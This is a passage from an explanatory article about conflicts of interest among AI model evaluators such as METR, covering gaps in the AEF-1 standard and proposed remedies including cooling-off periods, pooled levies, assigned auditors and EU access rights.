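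The donors' investments are harder to dismiss. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the research organisation RAND, which got the money from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors were early investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that RAND was always meant to pass the money to METR, but admits to having no proof.

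METR lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Their main donors, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn respectively, both invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman finds the same pattern across the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that sets standards for evaluators. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who once urged OpenAI to build a coalition of laboratories, later worked at Longview Philanthropy, and now runs Guidelight, which sets standards for AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about such ties if the companies were BP and Shell.

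He expects the reply that some donors, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have moved their shares into charities, but he doesn't think it settles much. He has a point, because a damning report on Anthropic could still shrink the charity's budget for such reports.

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good test, but METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

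### Friends, future employers and locked doors

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would usually have to step aside.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That fairly answers the concern about his board membership, though a stricter policy would also cover the period when the two sides were discussing it. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people from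 frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

METR's size also limits how much it can oversee. It has about 35 employees, and the six at Anthropic, roughly a sixth of the organisation, can't watch all of Anthropic's thousands of staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a narrower task that six people might manage, which is trying to confirm or disprove particular safety claims by the developer. They could check, for instance, whether a certain training run had the monitoring the company said it had.

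Gyges's best argument is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas the law requires a bank to let in its supervisors, who work for the government. Anthropic would suffer some embarrassment if METR announced that it had lost access, and that may be enough to protect METR for now. But METR can make that announcement only once, and afterwards it would know much less about Anthropic.

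### What AEF-1 covers

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded the forum and chairs it, so the evaluators wrote their own rules. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, went through the 19 pages looking for gaps:

| Possible conflict | Rule in AEF-1 | Gap |
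|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's staff work for the company | They must state whether they currently work for it or a direct competitor (§2.4(5)) | Job offers, recent jobs and past consulting |
| The company controls the evaluator | The company may not have organisational or financial control (§2.2) | Control by a competitor |
| A competitor owns part of the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose the stake (§2.4(3)) | The evaluator can still do the work |
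| Relatives own shares in the company | The rule covers shares held directly by a spouse or dependant | A sister's shares |
| Any other conflict | The evaluator must clearly disclose it (§2.4) | The evaluator decides what counts |

The gap over jobs has shown up in two METR reports. When METR assessed Anthropic shortly before the company's IPO, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist's answer on simultaneous employment was still "No", which was accurate. METR disclosed the talks even though that question didn't require it, and Bak-Coleman learned of them from METR's disclosures. In the other report, which covered OpenAI among others, the checklist didn't mention that a contributor had recently left OpenAI. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats anything in the previous 48 months as relevant.

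Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire keep assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

Bak-Coleman claims only that none of AEF-1's specific questions would catch a job offer. A defender of AEF-1 could reply that the general clause already covers one, since any honest evaluator would recognise it as a potential conflict. But people are bad at noticing their own conflicts, which is why checklists have specific questions.

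He also objects that AEF-1 doesn't deal with evaluators' fear of losing future access, or with donors' stakes in AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum partly addressed the first objection in a later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its more than 100 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, who wrote the facial recognition study with Timnit Gebru. They want companies to protect evaluators from retaliation over unflattering findings, let them speak directly to the board, and limit redactions to a few purposes and a fixed time. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

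Anthropic may already have failed to meet that last condition. Besides METR, it has chosen the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and in December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude.

### Is government the alternative?

Government evaluators don't depend on donors, and a law could give them access that no company can withdraw. The US evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House because of coordination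 problems with the Commerce Department.

Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money. It could use both, since its budget is $10 million a year and it has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. The White House has said it wants companies to police themselves, and one official told Curi that "these people are not 12-year-olds". Political pressure could also make the findings harsher. The same government tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency, so readers would have reason to doubt a harsh report on Claude from an office near the president.

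Publishing the evidence would help with both worries, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports, and Congress began asking why in August. Taxpayers fund the centre, so it does well on financial independence, but it currently does worse than METR on freedom to publish.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will make independent agencies in general less independent. One of these decisions, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to fire the people who run such agencies. If the paper is right, this loss of independence would outlast the current administration.

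Other governments are less exposed to pressure from the White House. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, helps fund METR. But British ministers also want AI companies to invest in the UK.

### What could make evaluators more independent?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a cooling-off period that would stop evaluators from assessing a company they had just left or were about to join. American law already has a similar rule for accountants. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its finance chief, the audit firm generally can't audit that company for a year.

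Evaluators barred from taking a job at Anthropic for a year would give up a great deal of money. Some people would refuse to become evaluators on those terms, and the field already has few experts. A less restrictive rule would let evaluators move but take them off any assessment of the company as soon as job talks begin.

Under a pooled levy, companies would all contribute to a fund from which an independent manager would pay the evaluators, so no company could punish a harsh evaluator by cancelling its contract. The levy would also reduce evaluators' dependence on donors who own AI shares. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes something like this, modelled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, the first of which was set up by boiler owners in 1866 after an explosion in Mannheim.

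A levy does little to make evaluators independent, however, if companies can still choose them, because companies will look for lenient ones. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees, accredit auditors and assign them to companies.

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. The researchers chose some of the plants at random, assigned their auditors, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the plants they visited cut their pollution.

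The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the assignment alone. Rechecking a chimney is much easier than rechecking whether a model conceals its aims. The Federation's fees would also be opt-in, so a company that feared a strict auditor might stay out.

None of these remedies gives evaluators access to the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company says to audits that can rule out serious deception. They don't think the top two levels are feasible yet, and even the second level requires more access to private information than evaluators usually get.

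The EU is closest to making such access a legal right. Its AI Act already lets the European Commission examine models, and draft rules would specify that this includes a model's weights (its learned parameters), the computers it runs on and every level of access the company's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, supports this because outsiders can't detect some risks just by sending a model questions.

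The Commission would still need people who know what to look for, and METR already advises the Commission's AI Office under a small contract. If METR's staff went into Anthropic for the Commission, they might still have friends there, but the company could no longer ask them to leave.
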